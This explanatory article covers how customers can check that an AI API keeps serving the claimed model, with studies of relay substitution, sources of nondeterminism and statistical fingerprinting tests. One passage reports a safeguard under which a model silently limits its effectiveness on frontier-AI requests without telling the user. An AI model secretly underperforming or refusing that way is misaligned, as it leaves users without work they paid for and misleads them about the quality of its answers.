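# Verifying that the model behind an AI API stays the same during a long session

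## What does it mean for the model behind an API to stay the same?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most companies that build on such models never have the weights. They buy access through an application programming interface (API), usually paying per token (a word or a piece of a word). Their software sends text to a server, specifies a model and receives text back. Models differ greatly in cost and quality, so a provider can profit by billing for one model and answering with a cheaper one. Some switches are innocent, such as when a provider under heavy load moves requests to a less busy variant.

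In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat checking which model an API is serving as a problem for an auditor who can send questions and read answers but cannot inspect the server. The claimed model is the one the provider says the API is serving. A substitute is any other model, or an altered version of the claimed one, that answers in its place.

### The path of a request

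Suppose a programmer buys access to Claude Opus 5.5 through a reseller. Her software writes a structured message with a model name, a limit on the length of the reply and the conversation so far. The message goes first to a relay, an intermediary that passes customers' requests to a model that someone else runs. Discount resellers are relays, and so are gateways such as OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models at one address. The relay reads the request, can alter it, and sends it to a provider. For an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, the relay may have a dozen providers to choose from. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found that OpenRouter prices for a single model differed by up to thirtyfold.

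The provider splits the text into tokens, may add its own instructions (a system prompt) in front, runs the weights on its processors and picks the reply one token at a time. The reply then goes back through the relay. The sample response in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* consists of an identifier, the text, a model name, the reason the reply ended and counts of input and output tokens.

Nothing in that list lets the customer check the weights. The weights stay on the provider's machines, and even when anyone can download a copy, the customer cannot see which file the provider loaded. The encrypted connection identifies only the machine at the other end, here the relay's, so it cannot show which model wrote the text.

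### Names, fingerprints and self-reports

The model name in a reply is a string that some server wrote. OpenAI's API can return a second label, `system_fingerprint`, which OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes as representing the backend configuration. If the provider is honest, a new fingerprint is a hint that something in the backend has changed. The hint can be noisy. In a forum post on older models, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a user reported two fingerprints from four requests to one model name. A dishonest provider can send any name and fingerprint, and a relay can overwrite the ones an honest provider sent. Tian (2026) therefore assumes in *Contagious Fingerprints* that an auditor of a relay can rely only on the text.

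Token counts are slightly better evidence, because models split text into tokens differently. They helped Parikh catch an endpoint that served Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. But a more careful operator could have reported the claimed model's token counts instead.

Asking a model to identify itself is a poor way to detect substitution. Tian found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached through DeepSeek's own API, called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, so a wrong name does not prove substitution. A correct name is even weaker evidence that the model is the claimed one, because every substitute gave the claimed model's name when Tian added the kind of system prompt a relay might use. Cai and colleagues gave three other models the instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", and the models mostly repeated the false name but occasionally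 contradicted it. Cai and colleagues also asked models for their parameter count and numerical precision, and the answers were reliable less than 5% of the time.

### A session is a series of separate requests

Most chat APIs handle a conversation as a series of separate requests, although it feels to the customer like one continuous exchange with one partner. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their basic interface as stateless, meaning the server keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software sends the entire history each time. A session is the series of requests that make up one conversation or agent task. Each request is longer than the last, and each can go to a different model.

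Anthropic tells developers that the earlier replies in a conversation history need not have come from Claude, and that developers may write synthetic ones. A substitute model that takes over at turn five receives the claimed model's first four replies, marked as its own, and continues from there. A coherent conversation is therefore no evidence that one model produced it.

Both companies can also store the conversation history. Anthropic has message threads in beta, which expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes stored conversations and a way to chain each response to the previous one. Storage saves the customer some bandwidth, though OpenAI still bills all the earlier input tokens in a chain again. It does not fix which model answers, because the server stores messages and tool results, and in OpenAI's examples the software names the model again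 in every call.

Under that billing, late turns cost the most. In Tian's eight-turn dialogues, turns five to eight accounted for 79% of all input tokens. A handoff, meaning a switch to a substitute model partway through a session, can therefore affect most of the bill even when the original model handles the early turns.

### Four meanings of "same model"

Whether the model has stayed the same depends on what the customer wants held constant. The narrowest requirement is that the weights stay identical. A stronger one is that the serving configuration also stays the same, meaning everything else that shapes the output: numerical precision, sampling settings, system prompt, reasoning effort, software and hardware.

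A customer might instead care only about behaviour. Cai and colleagues define honest service this way. Write P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the claimed model gives reply y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) for the probability that the API does. The service is honest if

$$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$$

for every prompt x that the customer might send. This is sameness of output distribution. The loosest standard is the same capability, where the replies may differ so long as the work comes out equally well.

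The same weights in the same configuration give the same output distribution, apart from rounding errors, and the same distribution gives the same capability. But the same capability does not imply the same distribution, and the same distribution does not imply the same weights and configuration. The same weights alone guarantee little, because the configuration can vary widely.

Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and computing time, alters the weights but can leave capability almost intact. Cai and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with a copy at 8-bit precision (FP8). The score fell from 78.2 to 77.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 88.4 to 87.5 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. For four models, they also trained text classifiers on 10,000 samples per version to tell originals from quantised copies, and accuracy stayed near 50%,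 no better than guessing. Quantisation had a larger effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose score on MATH, a harder set of problems, fell from 20.4 to 15.2. It is also debatable whether a quantised copy is a different model. Providers on OpenRouter that disclose precision list it as a property of the endpoint.

A system prompt changes what the model writes without changing its weights. Customers often cannot see it. Parikh found that a one-line question used 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. The surplus was the same on every message, which suggests a long hidden prefix, but he could not tell whether the developer or OpenRouter had added it. The reasoning setting can matter just as much. One endpoint advertised as Kimi K2.5 gave one-word answers that matched the older Kimi K2. When Parikh switched reasoning off at other providers of K2.5, the three that returned usable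 answers also matched K2. He counted the case as a probable difference in configuration, but the answers did not rule out that the endpoint was serving K2.

A test also has to match what the customer means by "the same model". Tian made harmless changes to open-weight models, including a new sampling temperature, an added system prompt and FP8 weights. A test using a classifier that recognises models by their writing flagged these changes at rates of 0 to 14%, close to the 5 to 7% it flagged by chance. Another version of the test measured how probable the text was under the claimed model's exact settings, and it flagged the temperature change in every session. Those flags would be false alarms to a customer who only wants to know which model answers, but not to one whose contract specifies the settings.

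### Why identical requests give different text

If a model always gave the same reply to the same request, an auditor with a trusted copy could compare texts letter by letter. Several things prevent this, and the first is deliberate. At each step the model assigns a score z to every token in its vocabulary, and the server draws the next token at random with probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

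where T is the temperature. With two candidate tokens scored 2 and 1, the first comes up 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At temperature zero the server always takes the top token, and the draw disappears.

The text can still vary because computers keep a limited number of digits, which makes the order of addition matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the same eight numbers, added in random orders, give 102 different totals. Thinking Machines attribute the variation in a model's output to batching. Servers process many customers' requests together, the size of the batch changes with traffic, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. They reject the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable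 order, because a model's forward pass repeats exactly when the server processes exactly the same set of requests. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, differences in the last digit can change which token is chosen when the top two scores are close. Every later token is then based on different preceding text.

These effects are not rare. Parikh cites a Thinking Machines experiment in which Qwen3 235B, at temperature zero, gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000 runs of one request. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services at temperature zero and compared the replies with those of their own copies of two small models; the outputs never matched exactly. Long sessions add another source of variation, because servers often store and reuse intermediate results from earlier in the conversation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in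 which 16-bit decoding from such a cache did not produce the same numbers as computing everything afresh.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) compares two modes of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. But the deterministic mode is optional, and customers cannot turn it on themselves. OpenAI lets customers fix the random seed, but its *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* warns that replies may differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. A single mismatch in text therefore doesn't prove that the model changed, so a check based on text alone has to be statistical.

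### Testing for a difference

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the claimed model is answering. The auditor tests this by sending requests, called probes, and measuring how surprising the replies would be if the hypothesis were true.

In a hypothetical example, the claimed model answers "heads" 70% of the time when asked in a fresh conversation to flip a coin, and each answer is independent of the others. The auditor plans to ask 20 times, expects about 14 heads, and decides to flag the session if there are 10 or fewer. The auditor gets nine heads and flags the session. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis. Here that is the probability of nine or fewer heads, which is 0.017.

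The claimed model itself would give 10 heads or fewer in 4.8% of sessions, so this is the rule's false-positive rate, the share of honest sessions that it wrongly flags. Its detection rate, the share of sessions with a substitute that it flags, is 87% if the substitute answers "heads" 40% of the time but only 24% if the substitute does so 60% of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence when the likely substitute resembles the claimed model.

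The p-value is not the probability that the provider is honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions have the 40% substitute. The rule flags about 87 of them and about 475 of the 9,900 honest sessions, so most flags are wrong.

In practice the auditor does not know the 70% in advance and has to collect a reference, a set of answers known to come from the claimed model. Cai and colleagues measure the distance between the reference and the API's answers. They then pool the answers, shuffle them, split them into two sets again and measure the new distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If the original two sets come from the same distribution, shuffling should make little difference to the distance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original.

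### How cryptographic challenge-response differs

Sending unpredictable questions and checking the answers resembles a standard method in cryptography. For example, a bank's computer may need to check that it is communicating with a particular card. The card holds a secret key, and the bank holds the matching public key. The bank sends a new, long random number, the card signs it with the secret key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. One valid signature is enough to identify the card, since nobody can feasibly produce one without the secret key, and a recording of an old exchange won't contain a signature of the new number.

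A language model has no secret that serves this purpose. A developer may guard the weights closely, but anyone with an account can buy the model's answers. A server that receives a probe can forward it to the claimed model, return the genuine reply, and use a substitute for ordinary requests. Fresh random questions stop the server from preparing its answers in advance, but they show only that it could reach the claimed model, not that it runs it. A substitute can also answer "heads", so the auditor needs many answers where the bank needs one.

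Ordinary challenge-response also has a forwarding problem, because a thief can pass the bank's number to a genuine card somewhere else and relay the signature. Secure protocols deal with this by using the same exchange to agree on a session key, then adding a tag to every later message that only a holder of that key could have made. The text of a model's reply has no such tag, so the server can answer a probe correctly at turn five and still send turn six to a different model.

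## How often do served models change without notice, and who changes them?

Nobody knows what share of API requests are answered by a model other than the one requested. The evidence comes from researchers' tests of relays and a few admissions by model developers about their own services. Depending on the study, 4% to 46% of the relay services or endpoints tested failed. Much of that variation comes from which relays the researchers chose and what they counted as a failure.

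### Which relays the researchers tested

The highest rate of unannounced changes comes from the least transparent sellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that use their own accounts to resell proprietary models in regions where the developer does not offer them, and that do not document where they send requests. OpenRouter falls outside this definition because it discloses its routing. Among papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, the researchers found 92 projects whose code called a language model's API, and 21 of them used a shadow API. A GitHub search for the same API addresses brought the total to 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals who give no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17.

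Zhang and colleagues tested only three of these services, which they chose for popularity, accessibility and range of models. They tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (one model at one service). They used LLMmap, a program that puts set questions to a model and identifies it by comparing the answers with a database. LLMmap identified a model other than the claimed one at 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%. One service had five of these mismatches, another had four and the third had two. The rate therefore depends on how three operators behave and is weak evidence about the other 14 services.

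*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. All of them let individuals register, and most were chosen only if they had an English website and accepted a credit card or PayPal, so they are more accessible than the shadow APIs. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's score with that of the official API. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price differed from the official API for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the two price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers had enlarged their sample after a pilot on low-price relays.

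Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, sent each of 55 questions five times to every model they tested at ten commercial gateways. They had trained classifiers to recognise each model from features such as the correctness, length and layout of its answers. The classifier attributed 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 API to GPT-5. Across the gateways, that figure ranged from 13% to 97%. The main results cover 31 pairings of a gateway with one of four models. The classifiers attributed at least 90% of answers to the claimed model in 11 pairings, and less than 60% in six.

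The endpoints that Parikh tested on OpenRouter did far better. The one-word answers from 92 of the 96 fitted the claimed model better than any other model. He tested only open-weight models, which may explain part of the difference. A provider can download those weights for free, so a substitute saves it only computing costs, while an honest reseller of GPT-5 has to buy every token. OpenRouter also discloses its routing, so a customer can trace a bad answer to a particular provider.

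| Study | Sample | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at 3 shadow APIs | LLMmap names another model | 11 of 24 endpoints |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays selling Astra or Opus 5 | Score on selected questions differs from the official API's | 9 of 20 relays; 14 of 36 relay–model pairs |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 gateways, 4 models | No pass mark; share of answers that look like the claimed model's | 13% to 97%, depending on gateway and model |
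| Parikh | 96 OpenRouter endpoints of 13 open-weight models | Another model fits the answers better | 4 of 96 endpoints |

### What the failures mean

A failed identity test does not always point to a cheaper model. Of the 11 failures that Zhang and colleagues found, four matched a small open-weight model from another lab. The model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B at two services, and the one sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B at one. In three more, a DeepSeek model matched an older DeepSeek version or a non-reasoning mode. The last four matched a newer or larger model from the right developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A relay operator trying to save money has little reason to make that swap, so either the operator accidentally mislabeled the model or LLMmap confused two similar models.

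The GPT-5 results are also doubtful. At the two services where GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, were only 2 to 8 points below those of the official API. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replacing GPT-5 with a 9-billion-parameter model should have lowered scores far more. They suggest that a substitute can perform about as well on standard tasks, but in their own check Qwen2.5-7B scored only 3% on AIME, compared with 14% for GPT-4o-mini. It seems more likely that LLMmap misidentified the model or that the services sent only some requests to a substitute.

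LLMmap did well in a controlled trial, wrongly flagging 3% of honest cases and missing 5% of substitutions. But none of the six endpoints in that trial served the right model with an altered system prompt, which is common at relays.

A relay can also pass an identity test and still give much worse answers. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at the same three services. But on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the model scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through each service. Zhang and colleagues guess that the services provided the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

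Tests for any difference in behaviour find more failures than tests of identity. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, and 22 of the 96 differed from their peers, though 18 of those 22 still matched the claimed model. The reasoning setting accounts for some of these differences. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every call at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on no calls at three, and on 38% of calls at the remaining one.

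The failure rate also depends on the questions used. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test, Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. With the same services and method, it rejected 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) on AIME questions and 16 (67%) on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Wu and colleagues call their flags "behavioral inconsistency" and make no claim about which model answered, because altered instructions, refusals or caching could also lower a score. One relay scored 19 points below the official API on Opus 5, but it also reported about 59,500 more input tokens per request, apparently because it added a coding tool's instructions to each question. Another relay was no longer flagged when the researchers excluded refusals.

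The test also misses substitutions. In simulations where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same developer, answered a quarter of the requests meant for Astra, the test flagged the substitution only 4% of the time. The number of relays that substitute models could therefore be higher or lower than the nine out of 20 that the test flagged.

The endpoint that was sold as Llama 4 Maverick but served Gemma 4 is the only clear substitution among Parikh's four exceptions. The Kimi K2.5 endpoint probably had its reasoning switched off. Answers from Mistral's own API for Mistral Small 3.2 came closest to a newer Mistral Small release in two of three runs, but a fixed hidden prompt could also have shifted them. The endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash looked like a Qwen model on one day and like Grok 4.5 on another, which remains unexplained.

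When Parikh reported the Maverick case in October 2026, the provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release of the model. It did not address the token counts, which exactly matched Gemma 4's. OpenRouter found the requests in its own records and reproduced the counts. Five days later, the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter.

One bad endpoint in 96 can still affect a large share of one model's customers. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick through OpenRouter without choosing a provider, and four responses had the token counts of the endpoint that served Gemma 4. Ten requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the risk for customers who let OpenRouter choose that day was clearly much higher than 1%.

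### Changes between weeks and within a conversation

Most of these results come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether a relay changes models. Wu and colleagues retested 35 of their 36 relay–model pairs after 11 to 18 days. Nine pairs had a flag both times and 19 had no flag either time. Five lost their flag and two gained one.

Some of these changes are small shifts across a threshold, but others are large. One relay's shortfall on Astra fell from 24 points to 3, and another's from 18 to 1. A relay that charged the official price scored slightly above the official API in the first round and 25 points below it in the second. In some of its later answers, it said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and Super Bowl LX had not happened yet, but at other times it answered the same questions correctly. That pattern fits mixed routing, in which some requests go to a substitute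 model, here one with older knowledge. Wu and colleagues did not run a dedicated retest of the official API against itself, so they cannot say how many flags would have changed by chance.

Lin and colleagues looked for model changes within a single conversation. In a 25-turn script, they gave the model an identity and a user's preference, then moved to unrelated topics. They checked the preference at turn 10 and later changed it. After more unrelated talk, they asked for the identity and the current preference in turns 24 and 25. They ran the script five times for each model at each gateway. They also recorded `system_fingerprint` and the share of input tokens that came from a cache, because a new model cannot reuse its predecessor's cache.

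Through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o passed every check, returned a single fingerprint and took 49% of its input from the cache. Through one gateway, the model called GPT-4o passed the first checkpoint in only three of the five runs, the second in one and the third in two. It returned four fingerprints and took 4% of its input from the cache. The gateway may have switched to a weaker model partway through, or it may have dropped the early part of the conversation to save tokens, which would harm the model's memory just as much.

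The results for GPT-4o-mini show that such a test is weak evidence of a model swap. OpenAI's own API passed in only one of five runs at turn 24 and two of five at turn 25. One gateway passed in four of five runs at both turns, with no cached input. If forgetting suggests a weaker substitute, that gateway was either serving a stronger model than the customer ordered or managing the conversation history differently. Eight of the ten gateways also returned more than one fingerprint for GPT-4o, but this can also happen when a provider is serving the correct model.

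### Changes by the developers themselves

A customer who buys directly from the developer avoids the relay but still depends on the developer's routing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an accidental failure of that routing. On 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

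A low rate per request can reach many sessions because sessions contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, a session of 50 requests would include at least one misrouted request with probability

$$1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 0.33.$$

Anthropic explains that its routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered one request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. Errors therefore clustered within sessions, which left more sessions unaffected than independent errors would have but did more harm to the rest. A spot check in a fresh conversation could also reach the right server while another session stayed on the wrong one.

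Anthropic describes the fault as a server configuration error and does not say that the servers ran different weights. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other could exclude the most probable token from selection. Anthropic also says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but customers cannot check this through the API.

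Anthropic took weeks to find these faults. Users began complaining in early August, and the company opened an investigation late in the month. It began deploying the routing fix on 4 September and reached the last platform two weeks later. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

In June 2026, Anthropic drew criticism for a deliberate change. The system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, stated that the model would detect "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and limit its effectiveness on them without telling the user. According to Willison (2026), who writes a weblog on language models, Anthropic apologised for making the safeguard invisible. It promised that flagged requests would now fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, and that the API would return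 a reason for the refusal. Cybersecurity and biology requests already fell back to Opus 4.8 visibly, and the apology did not concern them.

Anthropic hid the safeguard because it thought a hidden one could target requests more narrowly and let it release the model sooner. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. Anthropic now calls hiding it the wrong tradeoff, but if customers are notified when the filter catches a request, attackers can also learn which of their requests were caught.

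Even when the fallback is visible, one blocked request can change the model for the rest of a session. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by Constellation Research, the company's apps rerun a blocked Fable 5 request on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. They show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. The user knows about the change only if she reads the notice, and a customer who goes through a relay may not get one because the relay can remove it.

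### Which changes could an honest notice reveal?

A safety fallback is the easiest change to disclose. The developer decides when it happens and knows which model answered, so a customer who trusts the developer needs only to be told. Deliberate cost saving can be disclosed in the same way. A provider that shortens the reasoning, cuts the conversation history or moves requests to a cheaper variant under load could say so in its documentation or in each reply. If Zhang and colleagues guessed correctly about Gemini 2.5 Flash, the provider could have warned customers about the weak medical answers with a note on its price list.

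Customers are less likely to be notified of a model change when a relay uses undisclosed subcontractors, because every company in the chain has to pass the notice on. A relay may buy from another relay and repeat a false model name without knowing it is false. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, the official API counted 36 input tokens for a question to Astra. Two relays reported 4,416 tokens for the same question and a third reported 4,418, and all three counts included 4,224 cached tokens. This suggests that the relays share a supplier or software, though the researchers could not see which systems the relays used. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 shadow APIs run on open-source programs for pooling and redistributing access to models, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI.

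A model developer could also forward requests to another company's model. TIMEWELL, a Japanese website, reports an allegation that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, sent users' requests to Claude without telling them and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot had earlier denied a different allegation, that it trained its model on another model's answers (distillation). The forwarding claim is unproven, but a customer could not rule it out from the model name.

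Even an honest provider cannot warn customers about a fault it has not yet found, as was the case for Anthropic in early August 2025. A notice published afterwards helps customers decide which old results to repeat, but it cannot protect a running session.

Fraud is the only cause of a model change that an honest notice could never reveal, because a seller who gives the true model name is no longer committing fraud. None of the relay studies can show how common fraud is. Zhang and colleagues stress that a mismatched fingerprint does not establish the operator's intent, and the operators' identities are mostly unknown.

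Paying more does not reliably protect customers either. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost, although 24 is a small sample. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but LLMmap identified the model it served as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some resellers now display a "model verification passed" badge on their price pages, but they write the badge themselves, so a customer who doubts the model name has no reason to trust the badge.

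## How can a few random questions identify a model?

Auditing is simplest when one model answers every request, because every reply is then evidence about the same model. Several tests for this case rely on language models being bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100 and repeated the request 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

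Bruckner traces these habits to the tokenizer, to how often each answer occurs in the training text, and to the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Two models rarely share all three, so their answers differ over enough questions. One-word answers cost very little, so an auditor can ask hundreds of times.

### Ten answers and a likelihood ratio

Suppose an auditor has asked each of two models to name a colour enough times to know accurately how often it gives each answer. The frequencies below are invented.

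| Answer | Claimed model | Substitute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 60% | 70% | 0.86 |
| Green | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Teal | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| Any other | 5% | 5% | 1 |

The auditor now asks the API ten times, each time in a new conversation, and gets six blues, one green and three teals. The likelihood ratio is the probability of these answers under the claimed model divided by their probability under the substitute. If the answers are independent, the ratios multiply:

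$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.70}\right)^6 \times \frac{0.10}{0.20} \times \left(\frac{0.25}{0.05}\right)^3 \approx 0.40 \times 0.5 \times 125 \approx 25$$

The answers are 25 times as probable if the claimed model gave them as if the other model did. The three teals are all the evidence in its favour, and the six blues count slightly against it. If the auditor thought beforehand that the two models were equally likely, the probability that the claimed model gave the answers is now 25/26, or 96%.

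If the substitute had been answering, the evidence would have built up more slowly. Each of its answers divides the ratio by about 1.18 on average, so the auditor would typically need 28 answers to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the claimed model. A question on which the two models differ more would require fewer answers. But the ratio only compares these two models, so a high value cannot rule out a third model that gives each colour about as often as the claimed model does.

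### Profiles of 94 models

Parikh used this kind of calculation in his audit of OpenRouter, with 94 candidate models and 96 questions such as "Name a poet". Different models give many of the same answers, so the useful answers are the unusual ones that a model gives repeatedly, such as "petrichor" where most models answer "lavender".

Parikh collected eight answers to each question from every model. He then scored each candidate model on a new set of answers by adding up one term for each answer in the set:

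$$\log \frac{n + 0.1}{N + 0.1V}$$

In the fraction, n is the number of times the model gave that answer before, N is the total number of answers it gave to the question, and V is the number of different answers recorded across all the models, plus one. The fraction estimates the answer's probability. Without the added 0.1, a single answer that a model had never given before would reduce that model's probability to zero and eliminate it. The candidate with the highest total is the match.

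To measure accuracy, Parikh built the profiles from six of the eight answers and identified models from the other two. One answer to each of five questions identified the right model 28% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Using 40 questions raised this to 92.5%, and using all 96 raised it to 98.4%. For an auditor who only wants to confirm that an endpoint serves the model it claims to, these errors are false alarms. An honest endpoint would match some other model in 7.5% of 40-question trials. In a blind test at a second host, DeepInfra, the full set of questions identified all ten models.

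A system prompt makes the method less accurate. Parikh asked 14 models 31 questions, twice each, and identified them 98% of the time without a system prompt. Accuracy fell to 89% with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and to 86% with a made-up persona.

The method also has to match every model to one of its 94 profiles. If a provider serves a model that is not on the list, the program assigns it to the closest profile, which could be that of the claimed model. For the same reason, a quantised copy that keeps most of the original's behaviour will match the original.

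### Setting a threshold for one claimed model

Bruckner's test asks whether an endpoint serves the claimed model and does not try to name an alternative. The auditor first collects reference answers from a deployment she trusts, such as the developer's own API. She then measures how far the endpoint's answer frequencies are from the reference. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of frequencies P and Q with their average M:

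$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

The distance is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two models have no answer in common. For the invented colour frequencies, it is about 0.07. In Bruckner's data, the median distance on a single question was 0.489 between two different models and 0.075, purely because of chance, between two halves of the same model's answers. The two invented models would therefore be hard to tell apart from this one question at Bruckner's sample sizes, which were mostly 15 answers in each half.

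The full test has ten tasks, including numbers, letters, animals and a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner ran these 40 combinations on 165 models through OpenRouter for $34.44. An endpoint passes if its average distance from the reference is below a threshold. He reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test flags honest endpoints as often as it misses substitutes. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations, 9.5% with 16 (about 240 queries) and 23.3% with one.

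These rates are probably better than an auditor would get in practice. The honest trials compared two halves of one model's answers from the same collection run, which leaves out most ordinary variation between servers. The substitutes were all the other models in the study, most of which resemble the claimed model less than a cheaper version from the same developer would. When Bruckner took the reference from a different provider of the same model, a randomly chosen substitute looked less like the reference than a randomly chosen honest endpoint 88% of the time, down from 97%.

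Some providers of the same model also gave very different answers. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers, and in ten of them the distance between their answers was greater than for the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Quantisation is one possible cause, but he did not check which weights the providers used, so the result does not show how well the test detects quantised copies.

Heavy further training shifts a model's answers. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, yet its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama. Models sold as unrelated can also give very similar answers. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from Qwen3 235B, almost exactly the median distance between two halves of one model's answers. On Parikh's questions, each of these two models was also the other's closest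 match. This doesn't prove that Writer started from Qwen, but a provider could probably swap one for the other and pass either test.

When Parikh tried both scores on 40 questions asked once each, his likelihood score identified the model 92% of the time and the Jensen–Shannon distance 65%. One answer per question is too few to estimate frequencies, so the distance works well only when each question is repeated.

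*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) also relies on models being bad at producing random output. Its test, IRIS, prompts a model for coin flips, digits and bit strings, then passes 179 features of each reply to a trained classifier. The auditor sets the number of queries using a pilot on known models before contacting the suspect endpoint. According to Parikh, IRIS identified the correct endpoint out of 17 on OpenRouter 96.5% of the time after eight queries. It also separated 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which the researchers attribute to quantisation and differences in low-level software. For a customer who accepts any honest copy of the model, most of those 14 detected differences would be false alarms.

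### LLMmap's crafted questions

An older approach is to write better questions. In *LLMmap* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese designed questions to bring out differences between models, and trained a classifier to match the replies to a known version. According to Parikh, it identified 42 versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions.

*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes how a later version works. A language model converts each question and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. A second network condenses the eight question-and-reply pairs into one list of 384 numbers, the fingerprint. The program then returns the nearest match from a library that holds a fingerprint of every model the auditor wants to recognise.

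*Beyond QA Matching* also tested LLMmap on 22 models that developers had derived from others. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only five of them and in the top three for 11. An auditor who used it on a fine-tuned copy might therefore see that something was wrong but blame an unrelated model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, point out that fingerprints are unsuitable for detecting small changes to a model, such as quantisation, because researchers design them to survive such changes.

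### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

In *KBF* (knowledge-boundary fingerprinting), Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test a model on facts obscure enough that different models give different answers, but familiar enough that the claimed model always gives the same one. One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126 °C. A wrong answer is just as useful as a correct one, as long as the claimed model repeats it and other models don't share it.

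The researchers measured this trade-off on four models. On common facts, the other models matched the claimed model's answer 78% to 96% of the time, so these questions do little to distinguish the models. On very obscure facts, the claimed model matched its own earlier answer only 39% to 45% of the time. On facts near the boundary, it matched its own earlier answer 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models matched its answer 44% to 79% of the time.

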